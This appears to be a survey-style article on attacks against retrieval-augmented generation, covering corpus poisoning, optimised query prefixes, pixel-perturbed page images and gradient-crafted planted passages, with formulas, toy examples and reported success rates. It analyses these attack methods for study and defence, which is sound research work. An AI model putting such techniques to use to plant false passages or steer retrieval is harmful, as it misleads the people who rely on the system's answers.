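# Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Which Concepts of Adversarial Machine Learning Carry Over

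## Evasion, poisoning and how a retrieval-augmented system answers

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. The field developed around classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. An attacker can make a classifier err in two classical ways. In evasion, the attacker alters an input at test time, after the model has been trained, so that the model misclassifies it. In training-time poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model makes errors.

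Neither evasion nor poisoning quite describes attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system retrieves documents from a stored collection, the corpus, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Anyone who can add a text to the corpus may be able to change that answer. The planted text is stored data, like a poisoned training example, but no model is trained on it. It takes effect when someone asks a question and leaves the models' parameters unchanged, and in that respect it looks more like evasion.

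### Two attacks on a classifier

Write $f_\theta$ for a trained classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for a real input and $y$ for its correct label. A loss function $L$ gives a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. An evasion attack solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f_\theta(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker searches over altered inputs $x'$ whose distance $d(x, x')$ from the original is at most the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, while $\theta$ stays fixed. The bound is needed because the altered input must remain what it was. For example, people must still recognise a photograph, and an advertisement must still work as an advertisement.

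Suppose a spam filter adds 3 points for "prize" and 2 for "click", subtracts 2 for "meeting", and blocks any message with 4 points or more. A message containing "prize" and "click" scores 5 and is blocked. A spammer who can add only one word adds "meeting", which lowers the score to 3 and gets the message through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025; NIST AI 100-2e2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks of this kind on linear spam filters back to 2004.

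For classifiers with more than two classes, *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, uses the margin, which is the score for the true class minus the score for the closest competing class. The classifier errs when the margin falls below zero. An attacker may aim for any wrong class or a particular one, and if the model is differentiable, the gradient shows which small change to the input helps the attacker most. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) applied a gradient attack to several widely used classifiers and increased the attacker's knowledge and power over the input in steps, so that a designer could see how well the classifiers performed at each level of risk.

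Poisoning moves the attack back to the training stage. Let $T$ be the clean training set, $T_p$ the points that the attacker adds, $V$ a clean validation set, and $L(\theta; S)$ the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$ on a set $S$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{T_p} \; L(\theta^*; V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta; T \cup T_p)$$

This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. The inner part is the victim's ordinary training run, on data that now include $T_p$. In the outer part, the attacker chooses $T_p$ according to how badly the trained model performs. In principle, each candidate $T_p$ needs its own training run, so exact solutions take a lot of computation. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, reports that even when the attacker only flips labels, finding the best flips is NP-hard (no known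 algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general), and random flips can be far less effective. Attackers with limited knowledge of the victim's data or model can craft their points on a substitute and then use them against the victim.

Spam filters can also be attacked through their training data. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Nelson and colleagues trained a Bayesian filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail.

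The poison budget is the number of points the attacker may add, often given as a share of the training set. It plays the same role as $\varepsilon$ in evasion. The effect of the attack also depends on $V$. If $V$ is a broad sample, the attack degrades the model for everyone, and the operator can usually see this in routine accuracy figures. If $V$ contains only a handful of inputs chosen by the attacker, average accuracy may hardly change. Another variant is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

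### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Results obtained under different threat models are not directly comparable. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the headline results of different RAG studies cannot be ranked directly because the targets, the attackers' budgets and the assumptions differ.

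Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the system property the attacker violates. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system. An integrity violation makes it produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

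A white-box attacker can see a component's parameters, a black-box attacker cannot, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. In a RAG system, the attacker's knowledge can differ by component, since an operator may combine a public retrieval model with a proprietary language model. Knowledge of the corpus is separate from knowledge of either model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the models and their prior knowledge of the data. The four resulting types range from an "unaware observer", who can only ask questions and read the answers, to an "aware insider", who has both model access and prior knowledge of the data. The classification does not cover whether the attacker can write to the corpus, which is necessary for planting a text.

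Write access to the corpus is an attacker capability. The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on classifiers. Evasion requires control of test data, data poisoning requires control of training data, and backdoors typically require both. The list for generative systems is shorter but adds resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at runtime. An attacker who plants a text in a RAG corpus has resource control and needs no other capability.

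### From a question to an answer

Before a RAG system can answer questions, its operator gathers a corpus, which may hold public material such as Wikipedia or private material such as a hospital's records. The operator then splits each document into chunks short enough to index and retrieve on their own. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector that represents the text, so that similar texts have vectors that lie close together. A database stores the vectors.

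When a question $q$ arrives, the system embeds it too, and the retriever compares it with the stored vectors. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending retrieval, writes the score of a text $d$ as

$$s(q, d) = \mathrm{sim}(f_Q(q), f_D(d))$$

where $f_Q$ embeds questions, $f_D$ embeds texts, and sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The retriever returns the $k$ texts with the highest scores, the top-$k$. At this point a chunk becomes a passage, a text unit as the generator will see it.

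Many systems insert a reranker between retrieval and answer. The embedding of a chunk is a summary computed before the system receives the question. A reranker is a second, slower model that processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect when a passage is on the right subject but does not answer the question. It is too slow to run on the whole corpus, so the retriever supplies a longer list of candidates and the reranker reorders them.

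The system then puts the surviving passages and the question into one prompt, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer. In the notation of Arzanipour and colleagues, the retriever $R$ returns $D_q = R(q, D)$ from the corpus $D$, and the generator $G$ returns $y = G(q, D_q)$. The generator also draws on what it learned in training, so the passages influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

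No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. The similarity score measures how close a text is to the question, and for a question about a bridge, a false statement about it can score as high as a true one. According to *TRIS*, a standard RAG system trusts retrieved evidence by default. RAG is attractive because an operator can change what the system knows by editing the corpus, without retraining, but this makes the problem worse because anyone else who can edit the corpus can do the same.

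### One planted text in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show what a planted text does, though real embeddings have hundreds or more. Suppose someone asks what year a certain bridge opened, and the question has the embedding $(1, 0)$. The corpus holds two clean passages. Passage A gives the correct year, 1931, and passage B describes how painters restored the bridge decades later. An attacker adds a text that gives the year as 1948. All the vectors have length one, so the similarity between a text and the question is their dot product, which here is the text's first coordinate. The system retrieves two passages ($k = 2$) and has no reranker.

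| Text | Embedding | Score | Rank before the attack | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A (opened in 1931) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| Passage B (the restoration) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 2 | 3, outside the top two |
| Planted text (opened in 1948) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | absent | 1 |

The planted text displaces passage B but not passage A. The generator now has one passage that supports 1931 and another that supports 1948, and it has to produce an answer from both.

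To be retrieved, the planted text only had to beat the second-best clean passage, so any score above 0.60 would have been enough. An attacker who knows the corpus can work out that threshold, but one who doesn't has to aim for a high score. Passage A would also have been pushed out if a second planted text had scored above 0.80, or if the system had used $k = 1$. *RAGuard* (2026), which describes a layered defence, distinguishes in its threat model between a false passage that outranks the correct one and a false passage that appears beside the correct one and confuses the generator. The planted text in the example both outranks the correct passage and appears beside it.

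The attack doesn't affect retrieval for other questions. A question about the restoration might have the embedding $(0, 1)$. Passage B then scores 0.80, passage A 0.60 and the planted text 0.28, so the system retrieves the same two clean passages as before the attack. An operator who tested the system on a broad set of questions would probably see nothing wrong, much as with poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs.

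The size of the corpus hardly matters either. Adding a million clean passages that all score below 0.60 on the question about the opening year would cut the planted text's share of the corpus from a third to about one in a million, but the top two would not change. The share of bad data is a natural way to state an attacker's budget in training-time poisoning, but it can mislead in retrieval, and the literature has not settled on one unit. *RAGuard* tests poison at 5 to 30 per cent of the corpus, while *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing planted content, describes earlier attacks that succeeded with a few texts.

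The planted text enters the system as data but acts at test time, on fixed models, so it is unclear which concepts of adversarial machine learning still apply to it. A perturbation bound limits how far an input may move from an original, but the planted text has no original. A poison budget limits how much data the attacker contributes, but the theory behind it concerns what a model learns from that data, and no model is trained on the planted text. Certified robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, is also in doubt because someone must first define what the limit applies to.

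### Corpus poisoning

The established name for the attack is corpus poisoning: putting texts into the corpus so that a fixed system answers wrongly. Arzanipour and colleagues define it formally, under the name of data poisoning in RAG systems. Let $D$ be the original corpus and $D_{\mathrm{poi}}$ the set of planted texts, so that the corpus becomes $D' = D \cup D_{\mathrm{poi}}$. For a target question $q^*$, the attack succeeds if

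$$R(q^*; D') \cap D_{\mathrm{poi}} \neq \emptyset$$

In words, at least one planted text is among the passages that the retriever returns.

By this standard the attack on the bridge question has already succeeded, even if the generator then answers "1931". That seems too generous. *Needle-in-RAG* gives two necessary conditions for such attacks, that the retriever returns the planted text and that the text then has the intended effect on the generator, but the formal definition covers only the first. Attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's intended output, is stricter.

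The definition is also narrow in that the union $D \cup D_{\mathrm{poi}}$ only allows for added texts. *DenialRAG* (2026), which studies attacks with a single document, also includes attackers who modify an existing document. This difference matters because someone who rewrites the page behind passage A replaces the true year with the false one, so the generator receives no contradictory text.

A definition that includes the answer can take the same form as the two classical problems. Let $a^*$ be the answer that the attacker wants and $m$ the number of texts that the attacker can plant:

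$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{poi}}} \; \Pr\big[\,G(q^*, R(q^*; D \cup D_{\mathrm{poi}})) = a^*\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_{\mathrm{poi}}| \le m$$

The limit is on the number of items the attacker can plant, as in poisoning. There is no inner training problem, so the attacker faces fixed functions, as in evasion. The bound $\varepsilon$ no longer appears, so each planted text can be anything that passes the operator's checks.

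Researchers who compare this attack with ordinary poisoning tend to stress that it needs no training run. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a study of attacks on RAG-based assistants, notes that, unlike ordinary poisoning, the attack happens while the model is serving users and leaves the weights unchanged. It concludes that such attacks are easier to mount and harder to trace. The first claim is persuasive, since the attacker does not have to get anything into a training pipeline. The second is more doubtful, because the planted text sits in the corpus in readable form, a log of retrieved passages will show when it was used, and Xu and colleagues list two systems built to find the stored passages responsible for a bad answer. Repair also looks simpler. Deleting the planted text from the toy corpus restores the old top two at once, whereas exactly removing a training example's influence from a model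 requires retraining, either from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint.

The phrase "generative retrieval" sometimes means RAG, but it can also mean a model that answers a query by producing document identifiers from its own weights. Such a model has learned the corpus, so adding documents involves further training, and planting a text is again training-time poisoning.

Most of this work assumes an attacker with fairly limited powers. *Needle-in-RAG* describes the common threat model as write access to part of the corpus, no control over what users ask, and limited access to the models at best. In textbook evasion the attacker usually supplies the whole input, whereas in corpus poisoning the user supplies the question and the attacker supplies at most some of the retrieved text. *DenialRAG* lists channels through which outsiders or ordinary staff could add such text: Wikipedia edits, indexed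 web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and imports from third parties.

Researchers still disagree about how to classify the attack. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks in general as attacks during the training stage. For generative systems, they distinguish poisoning of data or models in the supply chain, direct prompting attacks by the system's own user, and indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in retrieved content steer the generator. They call planting texts in a RAG corpus "knowledge base poisoning", but classify it under indirect prompt injection, which resource control makes possible, as one technique for violating integrity. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which plants false statements in a corpus, describes its attack as related to prompt injection but distinct from it.

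*ToxicRAG* makes the better argument, at least for texts like the one about the bridge. The NIST report attributes injection to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through one channel. Even if an engineer fixed this completely, so that a generator never obeyed anything in a passage, the planted text would be just as dangerous, because it contains no instruction and the generator uses it as evidence, as it is meant to use passages. Grouping attacks by capability still helps an operator decide whom to let write to the corpus, but it is less useful for predicting which defences of the generator will work.

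Xu and colleagues classify attacks by the point in the pipeline where the attacker first acts, so false statements and hidden instructions fall into the same category when both arrive through the corpus. In their survey, which runs to April 2026, 42 of the 64 attack papers cover attacks that start in the corpus, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers intervene there. The other defences act later, at retrieval, at generation or through access control. The exact figures depend on how the papers were selected (experts picked 132 of 552 eligible works, and three more came from following references), but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

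## Small changes to the question or to a page image

Some attacks on RAG begin with a real input and change it slightly, as classical evasion does. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces them to computer vision, where changes too small for people to notice cause a model to make mistakes. It applies the idea to both documents and queries, although the person who controls one usually doesn't control the other.

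### Typing errors and optimised prefixes

The mildest changes to a question involve no attacker. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, inserted typing errors into 10 or 25 per cent of a question's words. They also had a language model make questions more formal, wordier or more ambiguous. They did not change the corpus, and they ran the altered questions through 12 systems, each pairing one of four retrievers with one of three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

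Keyword search was more robust to typing errors than embedding-based retrievers, but less robust to superfluous words. A likely reason for the first result is that a misspelled word only drops out of a keyword match, but can shift the embedding of the whole question. Typing errors also sharply reduced the generators' accuracy when they answered from memory, but accuracy mostly recovered when the researchers supplied the correct documents, especially at the 10 per cent level. Typing errors therefore seem to reduce accuracy mainly by disrupting retrieval.

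*Typos that Broke the RAG's Back*, a 2024 paper by Cho and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging variants, to find harmful typing errors. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) notes, these errors go into the corpus rather than the question, so the attacker needs control over documents.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, did attack the question. They put a prefix of 5 or 10 tokens (words or parts of words) in front of it and left the corpus untouched. Let $u$ be the question, $a$ the prefix, $a \Vert u$ the two joined together, and $M$ the embedding model. Let $e$ be the embedding of the correct passage and $e'$ the embedding of a wrong passage that the attacker has picked from the same corpus. In one version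 of the attack, the attacker looks for the prefix that minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(e', M(a \Vert u)\big) + \lambda \cos\big(e, M(a \Vert u)\big)$$

The first part pulls the question towards the wrong passage, the last term pushes it away from the correct one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the bridge example, suppose a prefix changes the question's embedding from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.60, 0.80)$. Passage A, which gives the opening year, now scores 0.96, and passage B, about the restoration, scores 1.00. A system that retrieves only one passage returns B and misses the opening year, even though every text in its corpus is true.

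Hu and colleagues tested this on four sets of 1,000 entries, about film professionals, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. They kept only questions for which the system had found the correct passage before the attack. Across four embedding models, the wrong passage came first for 11 to 72 per cent of questions and reached the top ten for 20 to 89 per cent. These figures measure retrieval, not how often the system gave a wrong answer. Even the model that was best at retrieval was vulnerable. Before the attack, it had found the correct passage for at least 97 per cent of questions in every set, but the attack put the wrong passage first for 19 to 72 per cent.

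Whether the change is small is also debatable. The search for a prefix starts from the words that matter most to the wrong passage's embedding. On one embedding model, Hu and colleagues' attack brought the wrong passage into the top ten for 30 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with at most 7 per cent for two methods borrowed from jailbreaking (getting a language model past its restrictions). If some of the starting words remain in the final prefix, which a limit on the number of tokens doesn't prevent, the altered question is partly about the wrong passage's subject, and a retriever that returns that passage has hardly made a mistake.

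### Who controls the question

Unlike a spammer, someone who asks a RAG system a question usually wants a correct answer and has no reason to add a misleading prefix to the question. Hu and colleagues specify what their attacker must know, but don't explain how the attacker would get the prefix into someone else's question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* calls attacks on prompts in general impractical without access to users' queries.

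The objection holds only when the person who supplies the query is also the one who relies on the answer. Suppose an insurer's staff check claims with a RAG system that uses the claimant's description as the query. The claimant controls the input and profits if the system retrieves the wrong clause of the policy. This is evasion in the classical sense, and the corpus stays intact. A malicious user may also want output that the operator has forbidden.

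A third party can also supply part of the query. An assistant that answers e-mail may build its query from the sender's text, and people copy prompt templates from websites. In these cases the user is the victim, and a few words from the attacker are enough for a prefix attack. But Hu and colleagues computed each prefix for a particular question. A third party who doesn't know the rest of the query would need a prefix that works for many questions, which is presumably harder to find.

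The operator can examine the query before retrieval. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on the embedding model's internal activations. The classifiers detected 79 to 100 per cent of the optimised prefixes, but those prefixes were not designed to evade detection.

An attacker who controls no part of the question has to guess what people will ask and change what the system retrieves for it.

### Altered page images

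Text extraction often loses the tables and charts in a PDF, so some RAG systems store a screenshot of each page instead. An embedding model maps questions and page images into the same vector space, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes the answer.

With images, the attacker can use gradients almost as in classical evasion because a pixel value, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount. The attacker computes how the retrieval score responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats. Images also have an obvious measure of distance, the largest change to any pixel value, so the bound $\varepsilon$ has a clear meaning again.

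Small changes add up because a page has so many pixels. If no pixel value $x_i$ may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the score $s$ can rise by roughly

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Suppose a page has a million pixel values and these derivatives have an average size of 0.00001, so their sizes sum to 10. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, about 0.031, the score can rise by 0.31. A page that started at 0.30 would reach 0.61 and beat passage B in the original bridge example.

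Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) used this bound of 8/255 in *One Pic is All it Takes*. They altered the pixels of a page that was irrelevant to every question and added the page to the corpus. They optimised the changes to make the page more similar to the targeted questions and the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer. The method comes from attacks on image classifiers, but the attacker needs write access to the corpus, as in corpus poisoning. The targeted attack is meant to affect one question or a few, while the universal attack is meant to make the system retrieve the page for every question and then refuse to answer.

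The table gives the share of targeted questions for which the system retrieved the altered page, when the attacker had white-box access to both models. The ranges cover three generators.

| Embedding model | One question, top 1 | One question, top 5 | All questions, top 1 | All questions, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
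| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

The samples are small. The researchers tested the targeted attack with five starting pages on a single question, so 60 per cent means three pages out of five. The universal results come from about 20 questions held back from the optimisation. On a second collection of pages, the targeted attack put the altered page first every time with all three embedding models. The universal attack did so for 71 to 73 per cent of questions with CLIP-L, but for no more than 5 per cent with ColPali or GME.

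CLIP-L is an older general-purpose model, whereas ColPali and GME are newer and suited to retrieving document pages. When Shereen and colleagues plotted the embeddings, CLIP-L's questions formed one cluster and its pages another. An altered page that moves into the question cluster is close to all the questions at once. In the other two models, questions and pages are mixed together, so no single point is close to every question. This may explain why those models resist the universal attack better, although a two-dimensional plot can distort distances. ColPali's scoring rule also contributes to its resistance. It gives each token its own vector and adds up the best match for each token of the question. When the researchers replaced the best match with an average, the universal attack's top-1 retrieval rate rose from 0 to 25 per cent. A targeted attack gets around this resistance because the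 page only has to be close to one question.

The generators offered less protection. When the altered page was the only one retrieved, seven of the nine model combinations gave the universal attack's refusal almost word for word. The targeted results are harder to interpret because the study scores how similar the answer is to the attacker's, with 1 being a verbatim match. Pages optimised for entirely different models, which had failed at retrieval, still averaged 0.46 when the researchers gave them to the generator anyway. One ColPali combination's average of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence of success.

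Most of these results also assume that the system retrieves a single page. With five pages, the similarity between one generator's output and the attacker's answer fell from 1.00 to about zero in the targeted attack on CLIP-L. An adaptive attack, optimised for five pages, raised the average similarity back to 0.57 with CLIP-L, but the average stayed near zero with ColPali and GME. An altered page seems to work best when it is the only page the generator receives. Rewording the question was a much weaker defence, and noticeably reduced retrieval of the altered page only with ColPali.

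Attackers also need to know which embedding model the system uses. A page optimised for other models never reached the top five. Attackers without this knowledge did better when they dropped the distance limit. Shereen and colleagues asked two commercial image generators to draw a page for a given question and false answer. Pages from Gemini-2.5-Flash ranked first in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and pages from GPT-5 in 20 to 40 per cent, though the GPT-5 pages brought the answers closer to the attacker's. The researchers attribute this partial success to the words drawn in the images.

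This makes it doubtful that the pixel bound constrains a real attacker much. The bound keeps a page looking harmless to anyone who inspects it, but a newly drawn page that looks ordinary would pass the same inspection. Since the attacker adds a page rather than overwriting one, the operator may have no original to compare it with.

### Edits to existing text

Text has no equivalent of the pixel bound, but researchers have tried to define one. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Saboteur*, start from a document $d$ that ranks too low for retrieval and look for an edit $\delta$ that solves

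$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\,G(q, R(q, D \cup \{d'\})) = y_q^*\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d' = d \oplus \delta, \;\; \mathrm{sim}(d, d') \ge \tau$$

Here $Q$ is the set of targeted questions, $y_q^*$ is the answer the attacker wants, and the bracket counts 1 for each question that gets that answer. The similarity between the edited text $d'$ and the original $d$ must be at least $\tau$. The attacker replaces individual words with words of similar meaning, guided by a substitute retriever trained on the documents that the real system returns. The attack success rate was 40 to 47 per cent across three generators when one edited document, with 3 to 5 per cent of its words changed, was added to the corpus. The tests covered 100 factual questions, on a corpus of 8.8 million passages, and 100 controversial topics.

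For most of the factual questions, however, there was no suitable document to edit. GPT-4o wrote one that already contained the false answer, and the "imperceptible" word swaps then lifted it into the top three. Adding a sentence with the false answer succeeded 40 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the edited document on the same generator. The experiment on controversial topics fits the description better, because the attackers edited real documents that took the side they wanted, but they still added the edited copy to the corpus alongside the original. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) formalises the case where the attacker replaces the original, so that the corpus becomes $(C \setminus \{d\}) \cup \{d \oplus \delta\}$, but its definition does not limit the size of $\delta$.

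Song and colleagues measure how small an edit is by the share of words changed, similarity as computed by the attacker's substitute retriever, and human ratings. Each measure has problems. Changing 1931 to 1948 in a passage of 110 words, the average length in their factual test, alters less than 1 per cent of the words and would probably barely change the embedding, yet it reverses the effect of the passage. The human judges gave the edited texts 4.2 to 4.5 points out of 5, against less than 2 for texts with overt instructions to the generator. But they were rating grammar and harmlessness, not whether a reader could spot the edit or whether the text was true.

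*RARE* (2025), a robustness benchmark, varies wording and answer separately. One change deletes only the answer from the correct chunk. Another translates the chunk into a different language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer. Deleting the answer changes fewer words than translating the chunk, but it leaves the user without an answer.

Defenders can avoid the problem by counting altered passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) treats an edit as the removal of one passage and the injection of another, so changing a single digit uses as much of the attacker's budget as rewriting the whole passage.

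## Passages optimised to be retrieved for many questions

An attacker who adds a new text to a corpus, instead of editing an old one, can choose every word of it. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used this freedom to create texts, each of which one retriever returned for thousands of questions the attacker had not seen. Later work has improved the method and shown that this retriever was unusually weak, but most gradient attacks on retrieval still use the same approach.

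### One text for each group of questions

The attacker has a sample of real questions and white-box access to the retriever. For a group of questions $Q$, the attacker looks for the text $a$ that maximises the average score

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} f_Q(q) \cdot f_D(a) \;=\; \bar{q} \cdot f_D(a), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} f_Q(q)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_D$ embed questions and texts as before, and the dot stands for the dot product. The two sides are equal because the dot product is linear. However many questions the group contains, the attacker has a single target, the group's centre $\bar{q}$. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used this shortcut to cut the time needed for one text from about four hours to 15 minutes.

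Finding a text whose embedding fits the target is harder. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 allow about $10^{135}$ sequences. Zhong and colleagues therefore used HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers. It starts from an ordinary passage, picks a position at random and uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token would raise the score there. It then computes the real score for the most promising tokens, keeps the best one and repeats. This second step is needed because the estimates are rough. In a test by Su and colleagues, the token with the highest estimate was the best one only 9 per cent of the time.

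No single text can be close to every question, so Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions with k-means, an algorithm that gathers nearby vectors into a chosen number of groups, and made one text per group. Each text was 50 tokens long and mostly gibberish, with a few words related to its group's subject.

The table shows their results on 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, measured as the share of new questions for which at least one planted text ranked in the top 20. These are retrieval rates, not attack success rates, because the experiments did not include a generator.

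| Retriever | 1 planted text | 10 planted texts | 50 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever learned without labelled pairs of questions and passages. Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on labelled pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions. The other three models also learned from labelled pairs. With 500 planted texts, less than 0.02 per cent of the corpus, the rate was at least 50 per cent for all five models.

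Li and colleagues reran the original code and reproduced most of the figures. The exception was Contriever-ms, where a single text reached 48.4 per cent instead of the published 0.5. They suspect a typing error in the original paper, but their rates for 10 and 50 texts were also well above the published ones, so one misprint can't explain the whole difference. Contriever-ms is probably much easier to attack than originally reported.

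The texts also worked in corpora they had not been optimised for. Zhong and colleagues took the 50 texts they had optimised for Contriever using Wikipedia questions and added them to other collections. At least one text reached the top 20 for 94 per cent of questions about finance, 97 per cent of questions from the forum Quora, 76 per cent of queries in a collection of scientific papers and 70 per cent in a collection of arguments. Much of this success must have come from texts made for quite different questions, because when the researchers planted only the text that suited the most similar original question, the rate for scientific papers fell to 25 per cent.

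### Better searches and narrower targets

HotFlip can waste effort by returning to a position where no swap helps. Su and colleagues' method, AGGD, compares candidate swaps across all positions and tries lower-ranked ones when the best fail. With one planted text, AGGD raised the share of questions for which that text ranked in the top 20 on the ANCE retriever from 66 to 81 per cent for Wikipedia questions and from 76 to 94 per cent for MS MARCO. The gains on the other retrievers were small or absent.

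The starting figure of 66 per cent is far higher than the 1 per cent in the table above, which is also for HotFlip, ANCE and one text. The main reason is probably that Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full corpus. Sampling removes most of the clean passages that would compete for the top 20, and even random token swaps reached 31 per cent. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but the absolute rates are weak evidence of how either would perform on a large corpus.

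Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, argue that earlier researchers chose unrealistic targets. Someone with a message to spread seldom cares about one exact question or about all questions, and is more likely to target everything people ask about a particular person or product. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, keeps the message fixed and optimises the tokens after it. It changes several tokens per round and discards any sequence that would turn into different tokens once written out as text, since an attacker can only add text to a corpus.

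They tested nine retrievers on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and counted a planted text as retrieved if it reached the top ten:

- For a single known question, one text came first every time, on all nine retrievers (50 questions each).
- For unseen questions on a chosen topic, such as Harry Potter, ten texts reached the top ten more than half the time on six of the nine.
- For a broad mix of unseen questions, 100 texts did so for only 5 to 20 per cent on most retrievers.

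Contriever was again an outlier, as one text reached its top ten for every unseen question on the chosen topics. Many studies of attacks on RAG have used Contriever as their test retriever, but Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that it does not represent other retrievers. The attack also works on newer retrievers built on language models. It again succeeded every time against single known questions. In the attacks on topics, only one of the three newer models tested was slightly more robust than the average of the earlier retrievers.

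To find out how often retrieving a hostile text changes the answer, Ben-Tov and Sharif put ten texts with a hostile message about Harry Potter into a chat application whose corpus was the seven novels. They had made the texts for a different corpus and different questions. For 65 per cent of the 20 questions tested, at least one of these texts was among the three passages retrieved, but only 35 per cent of the answers turned negative. Making the generator state a particular false answer is a further problem.

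### Why long vectors win

For a given question, the dot-product score depends on the length of the passage's vector as well as its direction:

$$f_Q(q) \cdot f_D(a) = \lVert f_Q(q) \rVert \, \lVert f_D(a) \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Cosine similarity uses only the last factor. In the bridge example all vectors had length one, so the two measures agreed. Now suppose the attacker wants one text to rank first for both the question about the opening year, $(1, 0)$, and the question about the restoration, $(0, 1)$. The attacker aims in the direction of their centre, halfway between them.

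| Text | Embedding | Dot product: opening year | Dot product: restoration | Cosine: either question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 or 0.60 |
| Passage B | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| Planted text, length 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Planted text, length 3 | (2.12, 2.12) | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

When its embedding has length one, the planted text ranks below passage A for one question and below passage B for the other. At length three, it ranks first for both questions by dot product, and would also rank first for most other questions within 90 degrees of it. By cosine similarity, it still scores 0.71 and ranks below the same passages. But if the system retrieves two passages, the planted text is retrieved even at length one, because 0.71 beats the second-best clean score of 0.60. Cosine similarity therefore removes the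 advantage of a longer embedding but keeps the advantage of being near the middle of many questions.

Retrievers differ in how much an attacker can lengthen a text's vector. Li and colleagues measured an average vector length of 8.51 for texts planted against Contriever, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the figures were 70.87 and 65.65. The same study also tested an attack that used no sample questions and instead aimed planted texts at the centres of groups of passages. On Contriever, planted texts amounting to 0.01 per cent of the corpus reached the top 20 for over 80 per cent of questions. In the smaller of the two corpora, which has 8,674 passages, 0.01 per cent is about one text.

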